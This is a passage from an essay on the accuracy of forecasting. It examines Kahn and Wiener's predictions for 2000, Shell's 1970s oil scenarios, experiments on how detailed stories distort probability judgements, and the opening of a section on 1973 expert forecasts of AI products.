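| 90–95 items each had a chance of 65–90 per cent | about 59–86 |
| Albright's judges | about 45 |
| Hines, counting only clear successes | 49 |
| Hines, counting close ones too | 74 |

The argument depends on taking the betting odds literally, and "give or take a factor of five" sounds like a rough remark. Kahn and Wiener may also have thought of the two lists as overlapping. However, the *Daedalus* article supports Muehlhauser's conclusion, because it introduced the same hundred items as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur". On the mildest reading of the book, the charge is wrong only if near misses count as successes, and on the other readings it holds even then.

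Muehlhauser compared Kahn and Wiener with people in ordinary calibration tests. Untrained subjects who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to medium or hard general-knowledge questions are typically right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse, although forecasting 33 years ahead is presumably harder than answering such questions.

He also gave reasons for caution. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts to estimate the chances of the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell whether a typical engineer would have scored 30 or 60 per cent. A score of 45 per cent could be impressive for a list of bold predictions, but even a high score would show no skill if the items were obvious. The closest thing to a baseline is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had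 come true or were on the way to doing so, and that experts did hardly any better than other people. By that rough comparison, Kahn and Wiener were about as accurate as other forecasters but unusually confident. RAND's 1964 Delphi panels did about as well, but they also published ranges of dates with their medians.

### Is "not a prediction" a fair defence?

Kahn and Wiener wrote in *The Year 2000* that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. This defence is fair for the war scenarios, which planners write partly to prevent the events described, and for the eight variations, which cannot all come true.

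The book's disclaimer does not cover the hundred innovations, because a statement that something "will almost certainly occur" by a given year is a prediction. The surprise-free projection is harder to classify. Kahn and Wiener told sceptical readers to use it as a standard for comparison and disagreement, which is a modest claim, but they also gave a "best estimate" of GNP for each major country, which is a forecast.

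Kahn offered another defence in a discussion printed in *Daedalus*, saying that someone who describes the future wrongly bears less responsibility than someone who recommends the wrong policy. He may be right about blame, but descriptions also affect policy. A government that expects cheap missile defence by 2000 will probably spend differently from one that doesn't, even if nobody recommends anything.

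Fred Iklé, a political scientist who wrote for the same issue, suggested a better way to judge such work. He separated predictions that guide a choice from those that entertain. A guiding prediction succeeds if it helps people choose a course of action that turns out more to their liking, whether or not anyone checks the prediction later. A futuristic novel only has to seem plausible, or at least possible, to its readers. Plausibility was also Kahn and Wiener's main test for a scenario, and by itself that test cannot distinguish a good scenario from a good novel. Distinguishing them would require evidence that the scenario led to a better decision.

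There is little evidence that Kahn's own scenarios changed anyone's mind. At the Hudson Institute's event for Kahn's centenary in 2022, William Schneider, who joined the institute in 1968, said that Kahn's views had strongly influenced President Reagan's 1983 plan for missile defence. But Kahn had openly argued for missile defence, so this example shows his influence as an advocate, not the effect of a scenario.

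At the same event Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, praised Kahn as the first Western observer to realise that Japan would become the world's second-largest economy. Kahn reached this conclusion in 1962 by extending Japan's growth rate of about 8 per cent a year. It was a good forecast, and Japan got there sooner than he expected. But if the institute counts it as a success, it should also count his failures, such as his forecast of human hibernation.

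## Royal Dutch Shell and the spread of scenarios to companies

Kahn's admirers struggled to name a decision that his scenarios had changed. People who promote scenarios in business usually cite Royal Dutch Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, whose planners adapted Kahn's method in the early 1970s. The planners warned of a disruption a year before the 1973 oil crisis, and Shell is popularly said to have come through the crisis better than its rivals. The evidence that managers acted on the warning in time, or that Shell made money by doing so, is much weaker than the evidence for the warning itself.

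### From the Hudson Institute to Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system that planned every stage of the business from the oil well to the petrol station. It looked six years ahead, with only the first year in detail. Pierre Wack, a French economist, led Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s. He wrote in *Scenarios* (1985), the first of two articles in the *Harvard Business Review*, that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". Six years was short for an oil company, because a new plant typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay for itself. Shell therefore began studying the year 2000, and its planners concluded that the industry could not keep expanding as it had.

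Ted Newland, a former Royal Air Force pilot who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria, took on much of this work. According to Fosbrook, Shell gave him the task after its executives learned that Exxon was using the Hudson Institute's conclusions from *The Year 2000*. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), a history based on Wack's papers, describes a 1967 exercise at the institute in which Kahn led Newland and Wack through possible futures to test the idea of "growth forever". But Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalled in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the institute had little to offer on energy itself. Shell had to supply its own analysis of oil.

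Wack first tried the method at Shell's French subsidiary, where the planners did not know whether natural gas would be plentiful, or whether France would open its oil market to foreign companies. Two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. Wack found them nearly useless, because they restated uncertainties managers already knew about and led to conflicting strategies. He spent the next few years trying to write scenarios that would help managers make decisions.

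### Wack's procedure

Wack began by separating what was already determined from what was still uncertain. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper basin of the Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can forecast a flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that, because the floods follow from rain that has already fallen.

Wack's team looked first at demand for oil. American oil and gas production had stopped growing, nuclear plants were not coming into service fast enough, and Japan's oil consumption was rising by about 20 per cent a year, so the extra oil would have to come mainly from the Middle East. The team then asked whether each producing country would want to pump that much. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had ample reserves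 but could not usefully spend the income. The team found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for the money, and concluded that producers would limit supply.

This conclusion is less certain than the flood because it depends on governments recognising their interests and acting on them, but it held up well. The planners had expected Gulf producers to dominate the energy market for perhaps 10 to 15 years, and oil prices collapsed about twelve years after the 1973 crisis. Wack's article came out shortly before the collapse, so he could not have adjusted the estimate to fit.

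The next step was to write a small set of contrasting scenarios. In September 1972 Wack's team presented six, in two families:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply is disrupted in 1975, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | The same disruption, and governments take control |
| A3 | The same disruption, and nobody solves it, so there is an energy crisis |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
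| B2 | Producers and consumers cooperate, and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Enough new oil appears to meet rising demand |

Most of Shell's managers implicitly believed in something like the B family of scenarios, and the planners wrote it partly to show them what they would have to accept. The planners called B3 the "three-miracles" scenario because it required huge discoveries, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each region at 30 per cent. If there were five regions and the discoveries were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

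Wack used probabilities in that argument but did not attach any to the scenarios. He wanted managers to understand the forces at work instead of choosing the likeliest number. In 1973 his team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Wack did not publish the calculation, but invented figures show how it might work. Suppose a manager can build a new refinery or modernise an old one:

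| | Disruption comes soon | Growth continues for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Lose $80 million | Earn $100 million |
| Modernise | Earn $20 million | Earn $40 million |

Modernising leads to a regret of $60 million if growth continues, and building leads to a regret of $100 million if the disruption comes. Modernising therefore limits the worst regret, whatever the probabilities. But a manager who wants the highest average profit should build if the chance of continued growth is above 62.5 per cent, and has to estimate that chance privately if the scenarios come without probabilities. In the boom of 1972 and early 1973, many at Shell would have put it high.

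Wack's last step was to change those private estimates. He thought every manager acts on a mental model of the world, and that a scenario fails if it doesn't change that model. His team therefore had to learn what managers took for granted. According to Fosbrook, the planners asked executives open questions, such as what they would want to know about the future if the interviewer were a wizard.

### What the planners said before the crisis

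Jefferson describes a paper from January 1971 in which Shell's planners could not conceive of oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. By that summer the planners were sending scenarios to senior executives. Wack lists four, including one in which producing governments tripled their take from each barrel when they renegotiated the Teheran price agreement in 1975. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, a history of British energy policy, counts three. Both report that the executives did not act on them.

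The six scenarios of September 1972 went first to top management and then to the next tier. The planners issued a book of scenarios in January 1973, and in May they followed it with a 38-page paper, known as the Pink Book, that urged the governments of oil-importing countries to prepare. The Pink Book contained a single scenario, which the planners admitted was an "extreme assumption". According to Turnbull, Wack and his colleagues were visiting those governments in October 1973, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours and Arab producers cut off oil.

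The planners were right that the market would become so tight that producers could raise prices sharply. They expected this to happen about two years later than it did, and they tied it to price negotiations, not a war. They also greatly underestimated the price. According to Jefferson, the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel, in the scenario called "Energy Crisis". By January 1974 the official price of Gulf crude was above $11. Jefferson, who was not yet working for Shell, had guessed $10 to $12 when its chairman asked him.

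Accounts also disagree about when the best-known image from this work, in which Shell is a canoeist who hears white water round the bend, first appeared. Wack dated "the Rapids" to his 1973 scenarios, before the embargo. Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, after the embargo. Jefferson was there in 1974 but not in 1973, so he may not have known of an earlier use. The date matters because, in the 1973 version as Wack described it, the planners called the disruption predetermined and the alternatives illusions, which amounts to a forecast. Shell's method was largely about prediction in 1973, although two former Shell planners, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* (2013) that it "has never really been about predicting the future".

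### Whether managers acted on the warning

Wack's account is the most useful evidence here because it went against his own interest. He thought that the 1972 presentations had won over many managers, but over the following months he found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were preparing for the disruption. The rest had found the scenarios interesting and carried on as before. He therefore redesigned the scenarios in 1973 and claimed more success for the new version. He added that if any managers still had doubts, "the events of October soon made them believers", but by then every oil company could see that there was a crisis.

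Shell may still have adjusted faster than its rivals. Wack argued that Shell's managers around the world already shared a vocabulary for the new conditions, so each subsidiary could respond in its own way without waiting for instructions. This is plausible, but he did not compare Shell with another company.

Some of Shell's competitors also anticipated trouble. Turnbull found that other oil companies had warned governments of shortages, and Andersson mentions a 1967 BP study that foresaw producers restricting supply. *A brief history*, a WikiEducator teaching page, says that Shell navigated the crisis when many competitors had failed to anticipate change, but if several companies saw the danger, the scenario method can't fully explain why Shell did.

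The historians Turnbull and Andersson both think that the scenarios were also meant to influence people outside the company. Turnbull argues that Shell used them to persuade Edward Heath's government in Britain to encourage energy saving, because lower demand would make oil companies less vulnerable to producers and to nationalisation. Andersson describes them as tools for shaping what governments and the public expected of the oil industry. A scenario that people believe can serve this purpose even if it is inaccurate.

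Shell (2013), in a booklet marking forty years of its scenarios, claimed that the 1973 set had gained it sums "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other plant or decided not to replace them. Jefferson supports part of this. In his experience, the planners influenced decisions mainly by cooling "ill-founded optimism" about heavy investment. In the mid-1970s he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that orders were rising because customers were rebuilding their stocks, not because of a lasting recovery. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against expanding refineries in Europe.

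Jefferson also describes a nuclear investment that lost money. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new type of nuclear reactor, and by 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built at a profit. Jimmy Davidson, who ran the planning department, later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. This is some of the clearest testimony that scenarios changed a big decision at Shell.

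The team's foresight did not last either. The magazine strategy+business credited scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors to the price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Jefferson's account of the first two differs. He says he had a hunch in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would be overthrown by his opponents, but only one colleague on the team agreed. He also calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who prepared too late for the later fall in prices. Jefferson has a stake in this account because it reflects well on him, but Andersson found that by the 1980s Shell's own scenario writers no longer thought the industry had navigated the oil crises successfully.

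### What would count as evidence of a benefit

Shell's profits in the 1970s don't show whether the scenarios helped, because the rise in oil prices gave all the large oil companies very large profits for a time. Refineries that Shell didn't build are also hard to credit to the scenarios. Demand grew more slowly everywhere after 1973, and rivals presumably cancelled plants too. Only cancellations that Shell made earlier than its rivals, or in greater numbers, could be credited to the scenarios.

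A fair test would start with a list of Shell's large investment decisions between September 1972 and October 1973, compiled from documents written at the time and including failures such as the reactor purchase. Researchers could then see which decisions managers had changed after a scenario presentation, and compare them with the decisions of companies of similar size that had no scenario team. If, by Wack's figure, about a third of Shell's decision centres prepared and the rest did not, somebody could also have compared the two groups' results over the next five years. Even then, the managers who listened may have been better managers to begin with. To rule that out, Shell would have had to choose at random which centres saw the scenarios first.

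None of the insiders offers a comparison of this kind. Wack described what he believed had changed in managers' minds, and Shell's booklet gives a total without a breakdown. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a veteran futurist's review of the method's record in companies, reports that where scenarios influenced corporate decisions, they did so because the team that wrote them stayed together to carry out what it had learned. This sounds sensible and fits Wack's difficulty in getting managers to act on other people's scenarios. But it is an explanation of successful cases in hindsight, and testing it would also require counting the teams that stayed together and changed nothing.

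### How other companies came to trust the method

Fosbrook found that General Electric had used scenarios before Shell, in a 1967 project on its business environment. Two years later the Hudson Institute began a study of the future of the corporation, which introduced many other firms to the method. Shell was one of the paying participants. Fosbrook also describes separate work at the Stanford Research Institute in California, where the engineer Willis Harman wrote alternative futures about changing human values. A colleague turned a diluted version of this work into reports for multinational companies, and it later became the basis of a system for sorting consumers by their attitudes.

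Scenarios spread from Shell largely through people who left. Andersson writes that in 1988 Wack, Napier Collyns and Peter Schwartz, all from Shell's planning department, created the Global Business Network, a consultancy that trained leaders of the world's largest multinationals in scenario writing. Its client list shows that companies wanted the method, though a company that sent its executives for training may never have used scenarios to make decisions.

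Fosbrook argues that these clients trusted the method mainly because of its practitioners' reputations. She draws on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, which people hold because others believe they have exceptional personal gifts. Forecasters who use a model can point to its data and equations, but a scenario has neither, so its audience has to rely more on the person presenting it.

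Her evidence comes partly from how Shell's planners described their work before they were famous. In 1979 Hans DuMoulin and John Eyre, two of the team's energy economists, published a plain account of scenarios as sets of hypotheses for coping with uncertain oil supplies. They had first submitted it to the *Harvard Business Review*, which rejected it late in the editorial process. In 1985 the journal published Wack, who wrote about changing how managers saw reality. Business writers then emphasized his long stays with gurus in India and Japan. They said his training in meditation had taught him to "see" what others missed, and they paid less attention to his decades as an economist.

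The business journalist Art Kleiner also wrote much of this literature. He wrote the first full portrait of Wack as a corporate heretic in 1989, and Fosbrook reports that Kleiner later ghostwrote two of the best-known books by former Shell planners, Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* and Arie de Geus's *The Living Company*. A reader who found the same story in all three might have taken them for independent sources. Davidson, who had hired Wack, told Jefferson in 2011 that the work was "not a one man show" and that the researchers behind it deserved credit.

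Turnbull accepts much of this but thinks Fosbrook goes too far in doubting that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy, since Wack's papers show that they did. The Gulf General Atomics purchase supports Turnbull's view. Fosbrook's doubt is stronger about whether the scenarios benefited Shell financially, because influencing a decision doesn't make it a good one. The surviving papers may not settle the financial question either, since former Shell planners assembled the collection and gave it to the University of Oxford.

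## Experiments on how detailed stories change probability judgements

Psychologists and management researchers have tested how stories about the future affect readers, though Shell never ran an experiment on its own scenarios. Their best-known finding is that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than the same event without the story, even though adding details can't make an event more probable. Studies of scenarios as planners use them have had more mixed results. Scenarios often change people's judgements, but there is little evidence that they make forecasts more accurate.

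### The conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule, two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone, whether or not the events are connected. Every future with both a drought and a famine is also a future with a famine, so a drought and a famine together cannot be more likely than a famine. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

A scenario is a conjunction of many steps, so its probability is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The chance is below half after four steps. A story can therefore be convincing at every step and still go wrong somewhere about nine times in ten. For the whole story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

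Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of an event given the ones before. If ten events are each 80 per cent likely but always happen together, perhaps because one government decision causes them all, the chance of all ten is 80 per cent, not 11. Also, 11 per cent is the chance of this particular story, not of its ending. A war can start in many ways, so war may be far more likely than any one account of how it begins.

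### The forecasters in Istanbul

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters follow the conjunction rule. Their subjects were 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs.

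One group judged how likely it was that Washington and Moscow would break off diplomatic relations entirely at some point in 1983. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow in that year. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. Tversky and Kahneman averaged the answers with the geometric mean, which stops a few high answers from dominating. They also asked a second pair of questions at the congress about American oil consumption, and had put similar pairs to 245 students in Canada that April.

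| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | With an added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union break off relations (added: Soviet invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent (added: dramatic price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (added: Californian earthquake causes it) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

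The forecasters rated the break in relations more than three times as likely when it came with an invasion. All three differences were statistically significant.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people often judge how probable an event is by how well it fits their picture of how the world works, a fit they called representativeness. Superpowers don't normally break off relations for no reason, so a break seems more plausible when it follows an invasion. Adding the invasion improves the fit even though it lowers the probability.

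They also proposed a more specific mechanism for stories that include a cause. People find it easier to judge how likely the effect is if the cause happens than how likely both are, and their answer to the first question raises their answer to the second. Suppose an invasion has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a break in relations 20 per cent of the time. The chance of both is 0.2 per cent, but a forecaster who starts from 20 per cent may not lower the estimate enough.

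Another of their experiments supports this account. They asked students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Age makes heart attacks more likely, and 58 per cent wrongly chose the second answer. When they removed this causal link by changing the second answer so that a different, unrelated man was over 55, only 29 per cent chose it.

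### What the Istanbul result does and doesn't establish

Each group of forecasters saw only one of the two statements, so nobody had a reason to read the plain one as "a break in relations without an invasion". The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point in reply to the objection that the forecasters read it that way.

The possibility that the longer question gave people useful information is harder to dismiss. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so a Soviet invasion was a serious possibility, but a forecaster who saw only the plain question might not have thought of it. If so, the story corrected an oversight by the group that saw the plain question. A reader commenting on the forum discussion *conjunction fallacy* noted that a contradiction between two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. The remedy might be to lower the estimate for the detailed story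 or to raise the one for the plain event.

Tversky and Kahneman's own results give this some support. In one problem about a businessman under police investigation, 23 per cent of students thought it likelier that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the statement said that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The researchers found that a motive raised estimates when it was plausible, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. Stories can usefully bring causes that aren't obvious to people's attention. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil result was weaker because anyone who imagines a huge fall in consumption thinks of a price rise anyway.

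But reminding people of an invasion does not fully justify the forecasters' answers. If the first group had overlooked that possibility, it should still have allowed for causes it couldn't name, as professional forecasters regularly have to. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in people who saw both options side by side, so nobody lacked information. They warned that they had designed their problems to produce the error, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

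Small changes in the question made this error much less common. When students estimated what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had them and were over 55, 65 per cent gave the higher figure to the narrower group. The share fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 per cent when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent when they did both.

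### When every outcome becomes more likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts over about two decades, asked experts to give probabilities to a full set of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. The probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but after the experts had imagined the outcomes in detail by working through scenarios, the total was higher.

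One of the exercises used stories in which Quebec secedes and the rest of Canada falls apart. Suppose an expert begins by giving 70 per cent to Canada staying whole, 20 per cent to Quebec leaving by itself and 10 per cent to a wider break-up. After thinking through the stories, the expert gives 65, 40 and 25, a total of 130. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100 but does not remove the effect of the stories, because the probability of Canada staying whole has still dropped from 70 per cent to 50.

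The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in the blog post *Mind Wide Open*. The exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. The most affected were specialists in the subject whom Tetlock calls "foxes", meaning experts who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, tended to dismiss odd possibilities, which protected them here. These results are a problem for the claim that scenarios cure overconfidence, because the open-minded experts whom the method should suit best did worst.

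The Canadian case does not clearly support Caplan's conclusion that more openness led to less accuracy. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. Experts who raised the chance of secession were further from what happened, but they may have been closer to a sensible estimate. Canada staying whole was also the status quo, and an exercise that makes people imagine change will tend to seem to reduce accuracy wherever little changes. A fair test would need many countries, including some that did break up.

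### Whether scenarios widen people's ranges

Scenario planners usually claim that the method reduces overconfidence, which often makes people's estimated ranges too narrow. In 1993 Schoemaker published two experiments on these ranges and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent. He suggested that scenarios help because two biases partly cancel. People underestimate how far the future may depart from their best guess, and vivid stories make unusual outcomes seem likelier than they are.

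The students in Schoemaker's experiments widened their ranges. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that these were business students who estimated quantities such as profit margins or market shares for a strategic problem they had chosen. The experiments had no comparison group without scenarios, so thinking about the problem for longer might have had the same effect.

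Kuhn and Sniezek used a comparison group in 1996 and got the opposite result from Schoemaker. Psychology students forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate up to five decades ahead, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. But Schoemaker measured the width of a range, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured how sure people felt about a single figure. Schoemaker's students also knew more about their subject.

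Neither result shows whether the forecasts were better. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this with 68 business students in Turkey in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. The students saw 20 weeks of past sales for six mobile phones and tablets, forecast the next week's sales, and estimated the chance that actual sales would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast. Some saw only the sales figures, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product.

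The students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average. Those who read mildly worded scenarios missed by 24, and those who read strongly worded ones by 23. Standard forecasting software missed by 11. The researchers' analysis suggested that students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen by chance, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the rise, and the pessimistic one seemed irrelevant.

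Scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. With or without scenarios, the students' answers implied that sales typically varied by about 5 or 6 units, but the true figure was 12.5 for the steadier products and 25 for the others. Only six of the 408 estimates of this variation were too high.

The scenarios in this experiment could not have improved the forecasts. Demand was constant, so any attention the students gave to reasons for change was bound to mislead them. A real scenario about a new competitor might contain facts that past sales do not. The experiment does show that people can't easily ignore a story that contains no useful information. Goodwin and colleagues also cite Schnaars and Topol, who found that scenarios made forecasters more confident but not more accurate.

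### Whether scenarios change decisions

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts' recommendations about real projects in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. Shipping executives, government planners and others assessed possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert was randomly assigned to one scenario, discussed it with a group, and then saw how other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios. The experts answered a questionnaire before the exercise, after working on their own scenario, and after seeing all the scenarios.

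In the second workshop, at an ocean port, the experts changed about 70 per cent of their judgements after seeing all the scenarios, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because some became surer and others less sure. Overall confidence did not change in the first workshop either.

Experts who considered a single scenario tended to change their judgements in its direction. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. When the investment was wasteful in the scenario, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. This evidence is weakened by the fact that each group voted on which investments were useful, so its members were partly agreeing with themselves. Experts who had been certain at the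 start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, so a single scenario had the least influence on the most confident experts.

The third workshop asked 27 experts how an agency should invest, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This result should interest planners most, since keeping options open is a sensible response to several possible futures. But none of the workshops had a comparison group, and a day of discussion with other experts might have had the same effect. The significance tests also treated 351 recommendations from 27 people as independent.

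*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) came closer to testing whether scenarios lead to better decisions. Players in a business simulation needed to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had worked very well for a player. Because the researchers designed the game so that switching was right, the study couldn't test whether the exercise would lead managers to drop a good strategy too soon.

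Scenarios can also change decisions by making people expect what they have pictured. W. Larry Gregory and Anne Duran's 2001 review of this research treated scenarios mainly as a way to get people to accept a forecast. In an earlier experiment by Gregory and colleagues, householders who imagined themselves using cable television were more likely to subscribe later than those who had only heard about its benefits. This effect may help a company sell subscriptions, but it leads people to accept a bad forecast as readily as a good one.

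### When a story helps and when it harms

Defenders of scenarios reply that these experiments judge the method by the wrong standard. The OTexts forecasting textbook's chapter *Scenario forecasting* accepts that each scenario may have a low probability. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argue that probabilities make sense only where someone can list all the possibilities, as with a pair of dice. People can seldom do this in business and politics, and scenarios are meant for cases where they can't.

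This defence is more careful than Kahn and Wiener's remark that history is often implausible, and it is partly right. People give no probability to an outcome they haven't thought of, and a story can bring it to their attention. But managers who get scenarios without probabilities, as Shell's did, still have to guess the probabilities, and they may base their guesses on how vivid the stories are.

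Derbyshire and colleagues also want more experiments, which they call extremely rare in research on scenarios. They report failing to reproduce Schoemaker's effect in a similar experiment, and they count the transport workshops as another failure. They therefore doubt that scenarios work by exploiting the conjunction error. The workshops are weak evidence for this because they measured confidence in recommendations, not the probability of combined events. If scenarios do not work through the conjunction error, Schoemaker's explanation of their benefit is wrong, but people who read scenarios may still make the error.

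Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible, and setting limits on its probability. The last use follows from the conjunction rule. Suppose a planner puts the chance of losing a supplier at 5 per cent, then reads a story in which a strike closes the supplier's port. If the planner judges a strike 10 per cent likely, and 80 per cent likely to cause the loss, the chance of losing the supplier by this route alone is 8 per cent. The planner can see that the original estimate was too low by estimating each step in the story and comparing the result with the chance of losing the supplier in any way.

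A story misleads readers when they judge its probability by its coherence, or forget the other ways events could unfold. Tversky and Kahneman warned that this leads people to overestimate the chance that plans will succeed. A plan with ten steps, each 95 per cent likely to succeed if the earlier ones do, has about a 60 per cent chance of working. Its success makes a single coherent story, while the 40 per cent chance of failure is spread over ten possible mishaps, each of which seems too unlikely to write about.

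Training may reduce the harm. In a forecasting tournament on world events, organisers gave some participants less than an hour of scenario training a year. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, they learned to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent, to question their assumptions, and to consider best and worst cases. Collins calls the tournament's training a rare exception to the rule that teaching people about their biases does little good. Other participants learned probabilistic reasoning instead, so the overall result is not evidence for scenario training in particular. But making probabilities add up to 100 per cent does address the error that Tetlock's experts made.

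Writers can't control how people read their scenarios. The futurist Cascio prefers to offer several so that nobody mistakes one for a prediction, but he finds that audiences drift towards the ones they like. When he offers only one, some people take it for a prediction anyway. Readers can protect themselves by writing down the chance that the outcome happens in any way at all before they read the story, then estimating the probability of each step as they read. Similar changes to the question sharply reduced the error among the students Tversky and Kahneman tested, though those students were estimating the health of living men, not predicting future events.

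## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress, from 1973 to 2026

AI researchers have been forecasting their own field since the early 1970s, first with Delphi and later mostly with surveys that ask each person once. The wording of a question can change people's estimates, as stories did in the previous experiments. In one series of surveys, rewording the question moves the expected date of human-level AI by more than half a century. In 1973 researchers expected several products decades too soon, but forecasters questioned in 2022 mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests.

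### Twenty-one products in 1973

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked 41 AI specialists when imagined products would exist as prototypes and when they would go on sale. They also asked whether the uses of each product were likely and desirable. Two of the organisers worked at Lockheed and two at the Stanford Research Institute. They described the exercise for engineers in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974).

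The organisers drew up a list of 21 products and tested it on a workshop of engineers in San Francisco, who acted as consultants to an imaginary company choosing its first product line. The engineers thought 13 of the products were likely to be available within 15 years. The specialists then answered three rounds of questionnaires. The magazine article gives expected prototype dates for nine products but no measure of how much the panel disagreed. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of how accurate these dates were, so the verdicts below rest on the general historical record.

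| Product | Prototype expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Arguable: fingerprints by the early 1980s, faces much later |
| Order taker that answers spoken questions | About 1980 | Arguable: a 1976 laboratory program knew about 1,000 words, but order lines came in the 1990s |
| Automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 | Arguable: programs of the 1970s made diagnoses, but doctors typed in the data |
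| Factory robot with hand–eye coordination | About 1980 | Yes, for simple jobs |
| Game player that learns a new game as a person does | 1980 | No: AlphaZero mastered three board games from their rules in 2017 |
| Robot tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | No: nothing came near until the 2020s |
| System that monitors incoming data and draws its own inferences | Early 1980s | No: nothing came near until the 2020s |
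| Typewriter that transcribes normal speech as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | No: programs first matched professional transcribers on a standard test in 2016 |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Arguable: a surgeon implanted an artificial heart in 1982, but nobody has built a replacement liver |

The four predictions that clearly failed came true 30 to 40 years late. All four required a machine to handle language or to cope with situations its programmers had not prepared for, and IEEE Spectrum listed both among the field's unsolved problems. The panel knew about these problems but underestimated how long they would take to solve, much as RAND's 1964 panel had with automatic translation.

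The organisers reported that answering all three rounds took about five hours and that some experts who disagreed with the approach replied half-heartedly. Panellists rated their own expertise, but experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so most ended up as "moderately expert". The organisers tried to correct for this with a technique from the Institute for the Future, though they doubted that any valid remedy existed. They found interviews after each round useful because panellists said things they had not written down.

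### What researchers expected of human-level machines

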